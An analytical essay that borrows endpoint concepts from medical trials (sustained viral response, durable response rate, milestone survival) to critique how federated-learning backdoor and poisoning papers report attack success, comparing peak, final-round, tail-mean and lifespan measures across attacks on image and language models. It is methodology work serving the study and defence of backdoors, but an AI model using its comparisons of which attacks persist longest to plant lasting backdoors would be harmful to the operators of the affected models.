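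The survival example fits poisoning well, except that ASR can either rise or fall over time. Two-year survival in a group can never be lower than three-year survival, so the direction of the error is known when the two are compared. ASR tends to rise while attackers are active and to fall after they leave, so a shorter experiment may make an attack look weaker or stronger. A reader cannot correct for the mismatch without knowing the schedule.

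Measurement validity can fail even when the probabilities are comparable. Someone, or more often another model, has to judge whether a chatbot's answer really was harmful. If the judge recognises a share $\text{TPR}$ of true successes and wrongly accepts a share $\text{FPR}$ of failures, and the true success probability is $\alpha$, then the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

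Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two chatbots both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each chatbot's answers correctly. The measured ASRs are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two. This is largely not a problem for image classifiers, since a program only has to check whether the predicted label is the target. With backdoors, coding errors, such as adding the trigger after preprocessing, are a more likely cause of invalid measurements.

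Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their argument to poisoning. They explicitly exclude attacks that need access to a model's weights or to fine-tuning, because these require a different set-up. The two conditions still seem reasonable for poisoning, but the threat model needs an extra element, because a jailbreaker attacks a finished model while a poisoner helps produce a new one in every run. The probability therefore has to average over runs as well as test inputs. Testing 9,000 images instead of 900 does not show how much the runs differ.

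They also exempt studies that only set out to show that something can happen, which include some of the work on backdoors. If Bagdasaryan and colleagues want to show that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a single round, one convincing run is enough. Comparability matters when someone ranks attacks or claims that a defence has halved the risk.

### What subtracting the control run corrects

A run without attackers, the equivalent of a trial's control arm, gives a background rate to subtract from an attack's ASR. *Federated Art Chase* includes a proper control, which uses the same clients, starting model and number of rounds but no poisoning. It reports background rates of 0.60% for its relabelling attack and 0.42% for its backdoor. The backdoor results below are percentages of 4,500 test images, and the subtracted figures are in percentage points.

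| Malicious clients (of 10) | ASR, plain averaging | Minus control | ASR, FLTrust | Minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | | 0.47 | |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 21.87 | 21.45 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 31.27 | 30.85 | 4.02 | 3.55 |
| 10 | 54.71 | 54.29 | 50.20 | 49.73 |

FLTrust is a defence in which the server gives more weight to updates that resemble one it computes from its own clean data. FLTrust has a separate control because combining updates differently produces a slightly different clean model.

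Subtracting the control's count hardly changes the large numbers, but it cuts the smallest ones by more than half. With one malicious client and plain averaging, the model assigned 33 triggered images to the target class, and the control assigned 19. The attack accounts for at most the other 14. With only one run per setting, even those could reflect small differences between runs.

The background rate matters far more for IBA's fitted trigger. Subtracting the rate of up to 60% that Dao and colleagues found before any poisoning from the later 100% leaves as little as 40 points, but this understates the attack in one sense, because an ASR cannot exceed 100%. Suppose that a clean model assigns a share $b$ of triggered inputs to the target anyway, and that the backdoor works on a share $\alpha$ of all inputs, regardless of whether the trigger alone already fools the model. The expected ASR is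 the judge formula with a perfect $\text{TPR}$ and an $\text{FPR}$ of $b$, so that

$$\text{ASR} = \alpha + b(1-\alpha), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-b}{1-b} = \frac{1-0.6}{1-0.6} = 100\%$$

Poisoning raised the success rate by 40 percentage points, and the attack then succeeded on every input that the trigger had not fooled before poisoning. The first figure is more useful for judging the added risk, and the second for judging the strength of the backdoor. For the sketches, the two calculations agree to within about a quarter of a point.

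The 60% is also a weaker control than the one for the sketches, because it was measured before the attack, not in a parallel run. The clean model would have kept changing over the following 300 rounds, and its response to the trigger might have changed too. IBA's attackers also adapt the trigger to the model, so a fair control would let them keep adapting it but stop them from sending poisoned updates. Testing the clean model with an old trigger, or with one designed for the poisoned model, could make the background rate look too low and the effect of poisoning look too large.

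Subtracting the control run's ASR also does not fully repair a faulty ASR formula. If a tester wrongly includes images that already belong to the target class, both runs gain the same fixed amount, which cancels out, but the difference between them is multiplied by $1 - 1/k$ for $k$ balanced classes. A true effect of 40 points appears as 36 with ten classes and as 20 with two. Subtraction does not correct for a mismatch between two papers' schedules or final rounds, since each control only removes the background rate from its own experiment.

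Finally, the part that subtraction removes may still be dangerous. If a trigger fools an unpoisoned model 60% of the time, the operator has a serious problem that screening clients for poisoned updates will not solve. This is a good reason to follow the CONSORT 2025 rule and report the result for each group as well as the difference.

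## How medicine separates a passing effect from a lasting one

Investigators can specify every part of an estimand and still measure at an unhelpful time. Some drugs work only while people take them, and others take months to start working. A single measurement on the last day of treatment does not reveal either pattern. Trial designers can build duration into an endpoint in several ways, and each requires a choice that can change the result.

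### Hepatitis C: testing again after treatment stops

Hepatitis C is a virus that infects the liver and eventually causes cirrhosis in at least 15 to 20% of the people who carry it. In the 1990s, the main treatment was months of interferon injections. Interferon can reduce the virus to a level that blood tests don't detect but fail to eliminate it, and the virus returns when the patient stops treatment. Doctors therefore distinguish an end-of-treatment response, which means no detectable virus when treatment ends, from a sustained response, which means none 12 or 24 weeks later.

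*Interferon Alfa-2b Alone or in Combination with Ribavirin as Initial Treatment* (McHutchison, Gordon and Schiff, 1998) reports a trial in which 912 patients took interferon for 24 or 48 weeks, alone or with the drug ribavirin. The investigators tested for the virus in the last week of treatment and again 24 weeks later, and made the later test the primary endpoint.

| Treatment | No detectable virus in last week | No detectable virus 24 weeks later | Relapse among responders |
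|---|---|---|---|
| Interferon, 24 weeks | 66 of 231 (29%) | 13 of 231 (6%) | 80% |
| Interferon, 48 weeks | 54 of 225 (24%) | 29 of 225 (13%) | 46% |
| Interferon and ribavirin, 24 weeks | 121 of 228 (53%) | 70 of 228 (31%) | 42% |
| Interferon and ribavirin, 48 weeks | 115 of 228 (50%) | 87 of 228 (38%) | 24% |

In the last week of treatment, the longer courses looked no better than the shorter ones. At the later test, 48 weeks of interferon alone had worked about twice as often as 24 weeks, and the longer combination course had also done somewhat better than the shorter one. The extra weeks mainly prevented relapse, which could be seen only after treatment stopped.

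Testing very early would have been misleading in another way. Of the 87 patients with a sustained response to the longer combination course, 51 had detectable virus until week 12 or 24, so a test at week 4 would have counted them as failures.

Comparing treatments on their last day can even rank them in the wrong order. Fried, Shiffman and colleagues (2002), in *Peginterferon alfa-2a plus ribavirin for chronic hepatitis C virus infection*, compared three 48-week treatments in 1,121 patients. At the end of treatment, peginterferon alone (a longer-acting form of interferon) had a higher response rate than ordinary interferon with ribavirin, 59% to 52%, but 24 weeks later its rate was much lower, 29% to 44%. Peginterferon with ribavirin had the highest rate both times, 69% and then 56%.

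The early lead of peginterferon alone could be chance, since a seven-point difference between groups of 224 and 444 patients has a 95% confidence interval of roughly -1 to 15 points. The later gap is unlikely to be chance. But some of the decline in each group may reflect missing data, because Fried and colleagues counted anyone with less than 20 weeks of follow-up as a failure.

Waiting longer than 24 weeks would add little. Patel and McHutchison, in *Initial treatment for chronic hepatitis C*, report that fewer than 5% of patients with a sustained response relapse over the next 5 to 12 years. Most relapses happen much sooner. In the trial described in *Novel Pegylated Interferon for the Treatment of Chronic Viral Hepatitis*, 85 of 86 patients had no detectable virus at the end of treatment. The percentages given for the four groups correspond to 72 such patients after 12 weeks and 69 after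 24. The number fell by 13 in the first 12 weeks and by only three in the next 12, so testing at 12 weeks gave nearly the same result as testing at 24.

Response on the last day of treatment is sometimes close to the lasting response. *Short versus standard treatment with pegylated interferon alfa-2A plus ribavirin* compared 12 and 24 weeks of treatment in patients whose virus had become undetectable within four weeks. Between the end of treatment and follow-up, response rates fell only from 86% to 83% with the short course and from 77% to 75% with the long one. But the investigators had to test the patients again to learn that relapse was so rare.

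### Melanoma: responses that last six months

Patients with advanced cancer often stay on a drug for as long as it seems to help, so investigators may have no common date for testing them after treatment. Investigators can instead require each patient's improvement to last a minimum time. The OPTiM trial did this for T-VEC, a modified herpes virus injected into melanomas that surgeons cannot remove. It assigned 295 patients to T-VEC and 141 to GM-CSF, a protein that stimulates the immune system.

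The primary endpoint was the durable response rate. *Durable response rate as an endpoint in cancer immunotherapy* (Kaufman, Andtbacka and colleagues, 2017) defines a durable response as a complete or partial response that begins within 12 months of starting treatment and lasts at least six months without interruption. In a complete response the tumours disappear, and in a partial response their total size shrinks by at least half.

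*Final analyses of OPTiM* (Andtbacka, Collichio and colleagues, 2019) reports that 31.5% of patients on T-VEC and 6.4% on GM-CSF had some response. The response was durable in 57 of 295 patients on T-VEC (19.3%) and 2 of 141 on GM-CSF (1.4%). Of the 93 patients who responded to T-VEC, 36 did not count as durable responders because their response was too short or began too late. The treating investigators, who knew which drug each patient received, made these assessments. In an earlier analysis, a committee that did not know counted 48 durable responses on T-VEC and three on GM-CSF, so T-VEC's advantage does not depend on the investigators' judgement.

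Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the six-month threshold is partly arbitrary. They chose it because older drugs rarely controlled melanoma for longer. Any such threshold discards information, because a response of five months counts the same as none, and one of seven months counts the same as one of four years.

Allowing a response to begin at any time in the first year probably mattered more than the exact threshold. In 23 of the 48 patients whom the committee counted as durable responders to T-VEC, the cancer got worse before it got better. T-VEC seems to work partly by provoking an immune reaction, which takes time and can make tumours swell. If the investigators had treated early growth as failure, they would have missed nearly half of the drug's lasting successes.

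### Survival at a fixed date

For many cancer drugs, the most important question is how long patients live. Trial reports usually give the median survival time, by which half the patients have died. The median does not show whether a few patients survive for many years. *Analysis of Survival Curves* (Damuzzo, Agnoletto and colleagues, 2019) discusses an alternative called milestone survival, which is the estimated share of patients still alive at a time the investigators choose in advance.

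One example is a melanoma trial that added either ipilimumab, an immunotherapy, or a placebo to chemotherapy. Median survival was only about two months longer with ipilimumab (11.2 months versus 9.1), but the share of patients alive after five years was about twice as high (18.2% versus 8.8%).

The result depends on the date, as Andtbacka and colleagues' survival figures for OPTiM show.

| Months since assignment | Alive, T-VEC | Alive, GM-CSF | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
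|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 73.7% | 69.1% | 4.6 (-4.7 to 13.8) |
| 24 | 49.8% | 40.3% | 9.5 (-0.5 to 19.6) |
| 36 | 38.9% | 30.4% | 8.4 (-1.2 to 18.0) |
| 48 | 34.5% | 23.9% | 10.6 (1.2 to 20.0) |

Only the interval at 48 months excludes zero. The estimated benefit hardly changes after month 24, so it would be wrong to conclude that the drug started working in year four. Yet someone who chose the date after seeing these figures could present the trial as a success or a failure.

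Later dates do not always make a drug look better either. Damuzzo and colleagues also looked at a lung cancer trial of gefitinib that measured progression-free survival, meaning that the patient is alive and the cancer has not grown. They found the largest difference at only eight months, a date between the two groups' medians, when 65.8% of patients in one group and 25.9% in the other were alive without cancer growth. They chose this date after seeing the curves, to illustrate the method.

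### Patients whose outcome is still unknown

Milestone percentages are usually estimated rather than counted, because some patients leave a trial early or join too late to reach the milestone before the trial ends. Statisticians call these patients' survival times censored, meaning that only a minimum is known. A backdoor's lifespan is censored in the same sense if the backdoor still works when the experiment stops.

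Suppose ten patients join a trial. Two die in month 6, three leave in month 9 while still alive, one dies in month 12, and the other four live longer. Counting the three who left as dead gives a 12-month survival rate of 40%, and counting them as survivors gives 70%. Excluding them gives 57% (four out of seven).

The usual solution, the Kaplan-Meier method, includes each patient for as long as there is information about them. In month 6, investigators were observing ten patients and eight survived. In month 12 they were observing five, and four survived. The estimate is

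$$\frac{8}{10}\times\frac{4}{5} = 64\%$$

This assumes that the three who left had the same prospects as those who stayed. If they left because they were getting worse, the true figure is probably lower.

### Average time in response

The restricted mean duration of response is the average time patients spend in response before a time limit, $\tau$, counting zero for anyone who never responds. It uses everything that happens up to $\tau$, whereas a milestone captures only one date and a durable response rate captures only whether each patient passed one threshold.

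Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Duration of Response vs Conventional Response Rates and Progression-Free Survival*, explain it as an area between two curves. Let $P(t)$ be the share of patients who are alive at time $t$ and whose cancer has not progressed. Let $Q(t)$ be the share who have not progressed, died or responded. The difference between the curves is the share of patients in response at that moment, so the average time in response is

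$$D(\tau) = \int_0^{\tau}\left[P(t) - Q(t)\right]dt$$

Here is an invented example with four patients and a limit of 12 months.

| Patient | Response begins | Cancer progresses | Months in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 2 | Month 8 | 6 |
| B | Month 3 | Not by month 12 | 9 |
| C | Never | Month 4 | 0 |
| D | Never | Month 6 | 0 |

The area under $P$ is the average time before progression, (8 + 12 + 4 + 6)/4 = 7.5 months. The area under $Q$ is the average time until either response or progression, (2 + 3 + 4 + 6)/4 = 3.75 months. The difference is the average time in response, 3.75 months, which is also the average of the last column.

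An average over responders alone would be 7.5 months, and it could rank a worse drug higher. If a drug helped only patient B, that average would rise to nine months even though the drug helped half as many people, while the restricted mean would fall to 2.25 months. Including everyone also preserves the randomised comparison. The restricted mean still depends on the time limit. With a limit of six months, A contributes four months and B three, so the mean is only 1.75 months.

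#### A simulation with immunotherapy trials

Hu and colleagues tested whether this measure could help a drug company decide, after a small trial, whether to pay for a large one. They created small trials by randomly drawing 50 or 100 patients per group from two completed trials of the immunotherapy pembrolizumab, and repeated this 5,000 times for each setting. The full trials had shown whether the drug extended survival, so they could count how often each measure detected a benefit.

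| Measure | Drug extended survival and delayed progression | Drug extended survival, but the progression curves crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted mean duration of response | 79.2–98.7% | 24.0–76.0% |
| Response rate | 67.0–96.0% | 10.5–38.0% |
| Average progression-free survival up to the limit | 47.5–93.3% | 3.0–19.0% |

Each range covers several settings, such as different time limits. The right-hand column comes from a bladder cancer trial in which progression-free survival was misleading. Its median was shorter on pembrolizumab than on chemotherapy (2.1 versus 3.3 months), but patients on pembrolizumab lived longer (10.3 versus 7.4 months). Time in response detected the benefit much more often, although in some settings it still missed it three times out of four.

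The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Hu and colleagues compared two dose schedules of pembrolizumab with similar survival, and time in response gave false alarms about as often as the significance threshold allows. But the two schedules also had nearly identical response rates, 33.7% and 32.9%, and similar progression-free survival. The simulation therefore does not cover a drug that prolongs responses without prolonging life, the case where this measure would be most likely to mislead.

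In one of the trials, the published averages also conflict with the response rates. Hu and colleagues report that patients spent an average of 4.9 months in response on pembrolizumab and 2.3 months on the comparison drug, up to month 12. They give response rates of 33.3% and 11.9%. Even if every responder had responded on the first day and stayed in response all year, the averages could not exceed 4.0 and 1.4 months. The two calculations may define a response differently. If so, some of the new measure's advantage may come from a looser definition of response rather than from taking duration into account.

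The team came from Johns Hopkins University and Merck, which makes pembrolizumab. Merck would benefit from a measure that shows immunotherapy's effects sooner, so a replication with other companies' drugs would be valuable.

### Comparing responders with non-responders

Comparing survival between patients with and without a lasting response is a biased test of whether such responses matter, because a patient has to live long enough to qualify as a responder. In OPTiM, a durable response took at least nine months to establish: three until the first full assessment and six for the response to last. Anyone who died in month 5 counted as a non-responder, even if their tumours were shrinking. Responders would therefore live longer on average even if responding made no difference to survival. Kaufman and colleagues call this lead-time bias.

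The bias can be large. Imagine 100 patients, half of whom die in month 3 and half in month 24, whatever doctors do. Suppose that ten of the longer-lived patients happen to have a durable response. Responders survive for 24 months on average, while the other 90 patients survive for

$$\frac{50\times 3 + 40\times 24}{90} \approx 12.3 \text{ months}$$

Responding seems to double survival, although it has no effect.

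Landmark analysis corrects this by comparing survival only from a chosen date onwards. Researchers leave out everyone who died or lost contact before that date and divide the remaining patients by whether they had already responded. With a landmark at month 9, the example has ten responders and 40 non-responders. All 50 die in month 24, so the apparent benefit disappears.

In OPTiM, the benefit remained. Kaufman and colleagues calculated a hazard ratio at each of three landmarks. This ratio is the death rate of patients with a durable response divided by that of patients without one.

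| Landmark | Patients still in the analysis | Already had a durable response | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 9 | 335 | 22 | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.48) |
| Month 12 | 304 | 36 | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.33) |
| Month 18 | 236 | 50 | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.44) |

With a later landmark, the analysis classifies more of the durable responders correctly but excludes more patients. At month 9, more than half of the 51 eventual durable responders had not yet qualified, and the analysis counts those still in it as non-responders. By month 18, nearly all had qualified, but the analysis leaves out 200 of the original 436 patients.

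Landmark analysis also does not make the two groups alike. Of the patients with a durable response, 82% had melanoma that had not spread to internal organs, compared with 57% of all patients. Adjusting for this and for previous treatment barely changed the hazard ratios, but the groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Kaufman and colleagues, some of whom worked for T-VEC's maker, Amgen, accept that they cannot show durable responses caused the longer survival. The randomised groups are a better guide to the effect of the drug itself. Comparing them gave a hazard ratio of 0.79 (confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00), a much smaller benefit that was only just distinguishable from chance.

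### Choosing the date from the question

Unlike treatments for hepatitis and melanoma, some treatments are better judged by an early endpoint. A dentist's anaesthetic should wear off within hours. If investigators tested for numbness the next morning, every good anaesthetic would fail, and one that had damaged a nerve might pass. Similarly, a patient in acute pain after an operation needs relief that day, and it doesn't matter whether the drug still works a month later. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reason similarly about backdoors when they count a single successful round as enough.

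Two treatments for the same symptom can need to be measured at different times. *Scrambler Therapy for Chronic Neuropathic Pain* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways of treating pain with electrodes on the skin. Transcutaneous electrical nerve stimulation (TENS) mostly relieves pain while the current is on, so investigators should measure its effect during treatment. Scrambler therapy is supposed to retrain the nervous system over about ten daily sessions, with relief that builds up and outlasts the treatment. If that is right, a trial that stops measuring pain on the last day of treatment would miss the relief that continues afterwards.

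There is some evidence for a late peak. In a pooled analysis of eight trials, discussed by Cho and colleagues, Mohamed and co-authors found that pain kept falling after the sessions ended. The drop from the starting level was largest around day 40, and pain was still below that level at day 90. But a fall from the starting level is weak evidence that a treatment works, because people often seek help when their pain is at its worst and then improve anyway. In one trial of 47 military service members, pain fell from 4.8 to 3.2 on a ten-point scale with sham treatment.

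Other trials suggest that the effect fades. Stowell-Campos and co-authors gave 20 stroke patients either five sessions of scrambler therapy or a sham. Immediately afterwards, pain had fallen by more than half in 70% of the treated group and 10% of the sham group. Four weeks later, the figures were 30% and 10%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The average reduction in pain at four weeks was still larger with scrambler therapy (2.57 points, against 0.25 with the sham), so whether the treatment appears to work at that point depends on the measure. In a trial of people with neuromyelitis optica, an autoimmune disease, improvements in anxiety and depression lasted 30 days but not 60.

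Cho and colleagues propose a primary endpoint between days 28 and 42, a secondary one on the last day of treatment, and follow-up to at least day 90. Two of them are officers of a society that trains scrambler therapists, and their primary window includes the supposed peak of the effect, so it may overstate the treatment's benefit. The last-day and follow-up measurements reduce that risk because they would reveal an early fade. Cho and colleagues accept that if the effect fades early, the later endpoint would show a smaller effect than the last day does.

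Even in a single trial, the right time to measure depends on the decision to be made. Fried and colleagues also examined the virus's response by week 12 of the 48-week course. Among patients taking peginterferon with ribavirin, 390 had an early response, but only 65% of them achieved a sustained one, so week 12 was much too early to declare a cure. It was the right time for a doctor to decide whether to spare a patient another 36 weeks of side effects, because 61 of the 63 patients without an early response never achieved a sustained one.

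## Peak, final-round and lasting attack success

In the hepatitis trials, a treatment that looked better on the last day of treatment could look worse 24 weeks later. A backdoor's measured success also depends on when it is measured, and there are more times to choose from. A single run may yield 600 ASR values, which a researcher must summarize in one or two numbers. There are at least seven ways to do this, and different papers use the same name for different ones.

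### Seven measures of one curve

Let $A_t$ be the ASR after round $t$, $T$ the last round of the run, and $e$ the last round in which the attackers take part. Round $e+s$ is the $s$-th round without them. The threshold $\kappa$ is usually 50%.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak ASR | $\max_{t \le T} A_t$ | Highest value in any round |
| Final-round ASR | $A_T$ | Value after the last round |
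| Tail-mean ASR | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T} A_t$ | Average over the last $m$ rounds |
| Total rounds above the threshold | $N = \#\{s \ge 1 : A_{e+s} > \kappa\}$ | Rounds after the attack in which the backdoor works, consecutive or not |
| Lifespan by first drop | $L_{\text{first}} = \min\{s \ge 1 : A_{e+s} \le \kappa\} - 1$ | Rounds before ASR first falls to the threshold |
| Lifespan by last round above | $L_{\text{last}} = \max\{s \ge 1 : A_{e+s} > \kappa\}$ | Last round in which the backdoor still works |
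| Lifespan until it stays below | $L_{\text{stay}} = \min\{s \ge 1 : A_{e+u} \le \kappa \text{ for all } u \ge s\}$ | First round from which ASR never recovers |

The last four measures cover only the rounds the experimenters observed. If ASR is still above the threshold in round $T$, the lifespan is censored. The average of $N$ over runs is the closest counterpart to the restricted mean duration of response, because it counts all the time in response up to a limit.

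For any curve,

$$L_{\text{first}} \le N \le L_{\text{last}}$$

and $L_{\text{stay}}$ is one round more than $L_{\text{last}}$ if the experiment lasts long enough to show it. When a backdoor fades steadily, the three quantities in the inequality are equal and the choice between them doesn't matter. They come apart when ASR crosses the threshold more than once.

### Confusing labels

People often confuse peak and final-round ASR. Tables may label either one simply "ASR", and the two are equal if the attack is still gaining strength when training ends. More specific labels can also mislead. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) studies federated learning without a server, where each client keeps its own model and averages it with those of its neighbours. Its "Max.ASR" is the highest ASR across honest clients, not across rounds, and its "Final.ASR" is that maximum at the end of training.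 In the default set-up, 17 of the 20 clients are honest. If one honest client's model has an ASR of 95% and the other 16 have 5%, Max.ASR is 95% although the average is about 10%.

*Resilient Federated Chain* (2026), which tests a blockchain-based defence, reports the final value, the best value and the average over the last ten of 100 rounds for both clean accuracy and ASR. It includes the average because the other two may hide large fluctuations, and the best value because an operator with test data can keep the best model of the run. Reporting the best value makes sense for clean accuracy but not for ASR, because an operator would choose the model with the highest clean accuracy, not the highest ASR. The relevant number would be the ASR of that model, which may be neither the peak nor the final value.

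Tail means also cover different periods. Dao and colleagues average the last 30 rounds of the attack window, while the attackers are still active. Chen and colleagues use the last tenth of training for their BSA, and *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* uses the last 100 of 200 rounds. In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) average rounds 51 to 60, just after a 50-round attack window. In medical terms, Dao and colleagues report an end-of-treatment response, and Qin and colleagues report an early follow-up.

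### Two attacks over ten rounds

Suppose that two attacks have the following ASRs, in percent, in the ten rounds after the attackers leave.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 95 | 20 | 90 | 15 | 92 | 18 | 94 | 22 | 91 | 96 |
| Attack B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Which attack is stronger depends on the measure. The threshold here is 50%, and the mean covers all ten rounds.

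| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak ASR | 96% | 60% | A |
| Final-round ASR | 96% | 60% | A |
| Mean ASR | 63.3% | 60% | A, barely |
| Total rounds above 50% | 6 | 10 | B |
| Lifespan by first drop | 1 round | At least 10 rounds | B |
| Lifespan by last round above | At least 10 rounds | At least 10 rounds | Unknown |

Ending the experiment two rounds earlier would change the result. After eight rounds, A's final-round ASR is 22% and its mean is 55.8%, so B scores higher on both. A still has the higher peak, at 95%.

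Lifespan also depends on the threshold. At 70%, B has a lifespan of zero by every definition because its ASR of 60% no longer counts as a working backdoor, while A still spends six rounds above the threshold. Any measure based on a threshold has this weakness, including the durable response rate in cancer trials.

### How papers define lifespan

Zhang and colleagues introduced lifespan as a measure in their paper on the Neurotoxin attack. They describe it as the first round in which ASR drops below the threshold, but their formula gives the last round in which ASR is above it. For attack A, the description gives a lifespan of two rounds, because it counts the round of the drop, and the formula gives ten. Their own example is less ambiguous because ASR falls fairly steadily. In the Reddit model, the ASR of an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. Neurotoxin's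 took 67 rounds to fall below 50% and was still above zero after 170. Neurotoxin lasted about six times as long when measured to 50% and at least seven times as long when measured to zero.

In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) say they follow Zhang and colleagues, and they count from the round in which the attacker finishes to the last round above the threshold. *SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2025) also uses the last round above the threshold, but its formula counts from the round in which the attack begins. Applied literally, the formula would give a lifespan of about 100 rounds to a backdoor that vanished as soon as a 100-round attack ended.

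The published lifespans do not seem to follow that formula. In a word-prediction test with 100 rounds of attack, Choe and colleagues report lifespans of 36 rounds for an ordinary backdoor, 118 for Neurotoxin and 166 for their own attack, SDBA, at a threshold of 3%. The ordinary backdoor worked well while the attack continued, so its lifespan could not be as short as 36 rounds if counted from the beginning. The text describes these figures as rounds after the attack ended, which is probably right. Someone who reused the formula would get lifespans about 100 rounds too high.

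Choe and colleagues report lifespans for several thresholds, so we can see how much the choice of threshold matters. The lifespans below come from tests in which the server added a little random noise to weaken backdoors.

| Language model | Threshold | Neurotoxin | SDBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (small) | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| LSTM (small) | 30% | 63 | 113 |
| LSTM (small) | 3% | 133 | 218 |
| GPT-2 (larger) | 80% | 128 | 144 |
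| GPT-2 (larger) | 50% | 188 | 380 |
| GPT-2 (larger) | 20% | 208 | 382 |

On the small model, the two attacks tie at the 50% threshold, but SDBA lasts 85 rounds longer at the 3% threshold. On GPT-2, SDBA lasts 16 rounds longer at 80% and 192 rounds longer at 50%. Reporting only one threshold could make SDBA look like either a slight improvement or a large one.

With a different defence, which limits the size of each update, SDBA's lifespan on GPT-2 was 561 rounds at both the 50% and 20% thresholds. Either ASR fell from above 50% to below 20% in a single round, or the experiment ended while the backdoor was still working, in which case 561 is a minimum.

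### Similar averages with very different lifespans

BackFed provides the best evidence that these differences arise in practice. Dao and colleagues report a tail mean, a peak and a lifespan for each of five attacks under eight ways of combining updates. They first trained an image model without attackers for 2,000 rounds, until its clean accuracy was 74%. For each defence, they then ran 300 more honest rounds to let the model adjust, 300 rounds of attack and 300 of follow-up. The figures below are for a fixed trigger pattern on CIFAR-10, with 10% malicious clients drawn at random.

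| How the server combines updates | Tail-mean ASR | Peak ASR | Lifespan (rounds above 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 |
| RFA (a median of whole updates) | 81.0% | 95.9% | 70 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 |
| Krum | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0 |
| FoolsGold (less weight for similar updates) | 86.5% | 99.6% | 30 |
| RobustLR (robust learning rate) | 11.3% | 100.0% | 97 |
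| Norm clipping (a limit on update size) | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 |

Plain averaging and the median have almost the same tail mean, but the backdoor lasted 263 rounds under one and six under the other. Across all eight rules, tail mean and lifespan are almost uncorrelated (rank correlation -0.07). The backdoor lasted only 30 rounds under FoolsGold and 20 under trimmed mean, the two rules with the highest tail means.

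One possible reason is how fast the server changes the model. Some rules apply only a fraction of the combined update each round, and this fraction is called the server learning rate. Dao and colleagues found that a high rate helps a backdoor take hold quickly but also helps honest training erase it quickly, while a low rate slows both. They set the rate to 0.1 for every defence that has one. If the median rule has no such rate, the backdoor's short lifespan under that rule may partly reflect a faster-changing model rather than a better defence.

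The threshold also affects the comparison. Under plain averaging, ASR at the end of the attack was only about eight points above the 50% threshold. A 60% threshold would probably have cut the 263 rounds drastically, since the tail mean was already below 60%.

A lifespan of zero can be equally misleading. The distributed trigger had a lifespan of zero under plain averaging, but its ASR had never exceeded 46.1%. That ASR might have stayed near 40% for all 300 follow-up rounds or disappeared in the first. To separate durability from strength, a researcher could count the rounds until ASR falls to half of what it was when the attack ended.

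#### An unexplained result under RobustLR

The RobustLR row is strange. ASR averaged 11.3% at the end of the attack, yet it had peaked at 100%, and the lifespan after the attack was 97 rounds. Dao and colleagues do not explain this.

They define lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack for which ASR "remains above" the threshold, which could describe several of the formulas. Under the first-drop definition, ASR would have had to jump above 50% just as the attackers left and stay there for 97 rounds. It seems more likely that ASR swung widely and that the software either counted all the rounds above 50% or recorded the position of the last one.

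The swings may have little to do with the backdoor. All five attacks peaked at exactly 100% under RobustLR on CIFAR-10, including the distributed trigger that never reached 50% under plain averaging. An unstable model that sometimes assigned nearly every picture to the target class would produce this pattern. In a separate test without attackers, models trained from scratch reached a clean accuracy of 27.9% with RobustLR and 74.8% with plain averaging, so the defence can damage a model. Clean accuracy in the rounds with 100% ASR would help to settle this, because it would be close to 10% if the model were assigning every picture to the same class.

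#### Lifespans that stop at 299

Dao and colleagues report 80 backdoor lifespans for CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, and 17 of them are exactly 299 rounds. Follow-up ended at that point, so these backdoors lasted at least 299 rounds, but their true lifespans are unknown. An average that used 299 for them would be too low, and the defences that share this value cannot be ranked.

Fifteen of the 17 belong to IBA, whose trigger fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning. Because that background rate is higher than the 50% threshold, the measured lifespan on CIFAR-10 might never end, even if honest training removed every trace of the poisoning. A threshold for this attack needs to be well above the background rate, or the researcher should subtract that rate first.

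Sometimes the choice of measure hardly matters. Dao and colleagues tested an attack on two language tasks, with 200 rounds of attack and 200 of follow-up. ASR stayed above 95% throughout the follow-up, and on the Reddit task it fell by less than one percentage point in the last 50 rounds. Final-round ASR, the tail mean and the number of rounds above 50% all show that the attack worked and lasted through the follow-up. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary backdoor faded much faster on Reddit, but they used different triggers and a server that limited the size of updates.

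### A weaker attack that may last longer

An attack with a higher peak could be less durable. Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *STAIN-FL* with a model that detects crimes and accidents in surveillance video. Four clients, one of them malicious, represented four agencies and trained the model for 1,000 rounds on 1,900 videos. ASR was the share of abnormal videos filmed in low light that the model classified as normal. The attack began in round 50 and was either sparse, with pauses between poisoned rounds, or continuous.

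Kaur and colleagues tested both versions with plain averaging and with FedProx, a variant that discourages clients from moving far from the shared model. They also varied one setting of the attack over five values and repeated every combination five times. The table gives averages over the five values.

| Server method | Attack | Peak ASR | Drop in clean accuracy | Rounds to settle below 25% ASR | Total rounds at 25% ASR or above |
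|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Sparse | 56.7% | 1.66% | 120 | 336 |
| Plain averaging | Continuous | 77.1% | 7.51% | 82 | 301 |
| FedProx | Sparse | 54.2% | 1.03% | 119 | 308 |
| FedProx | Continuous | 72.6% | 4.23% | 136 | 316 |

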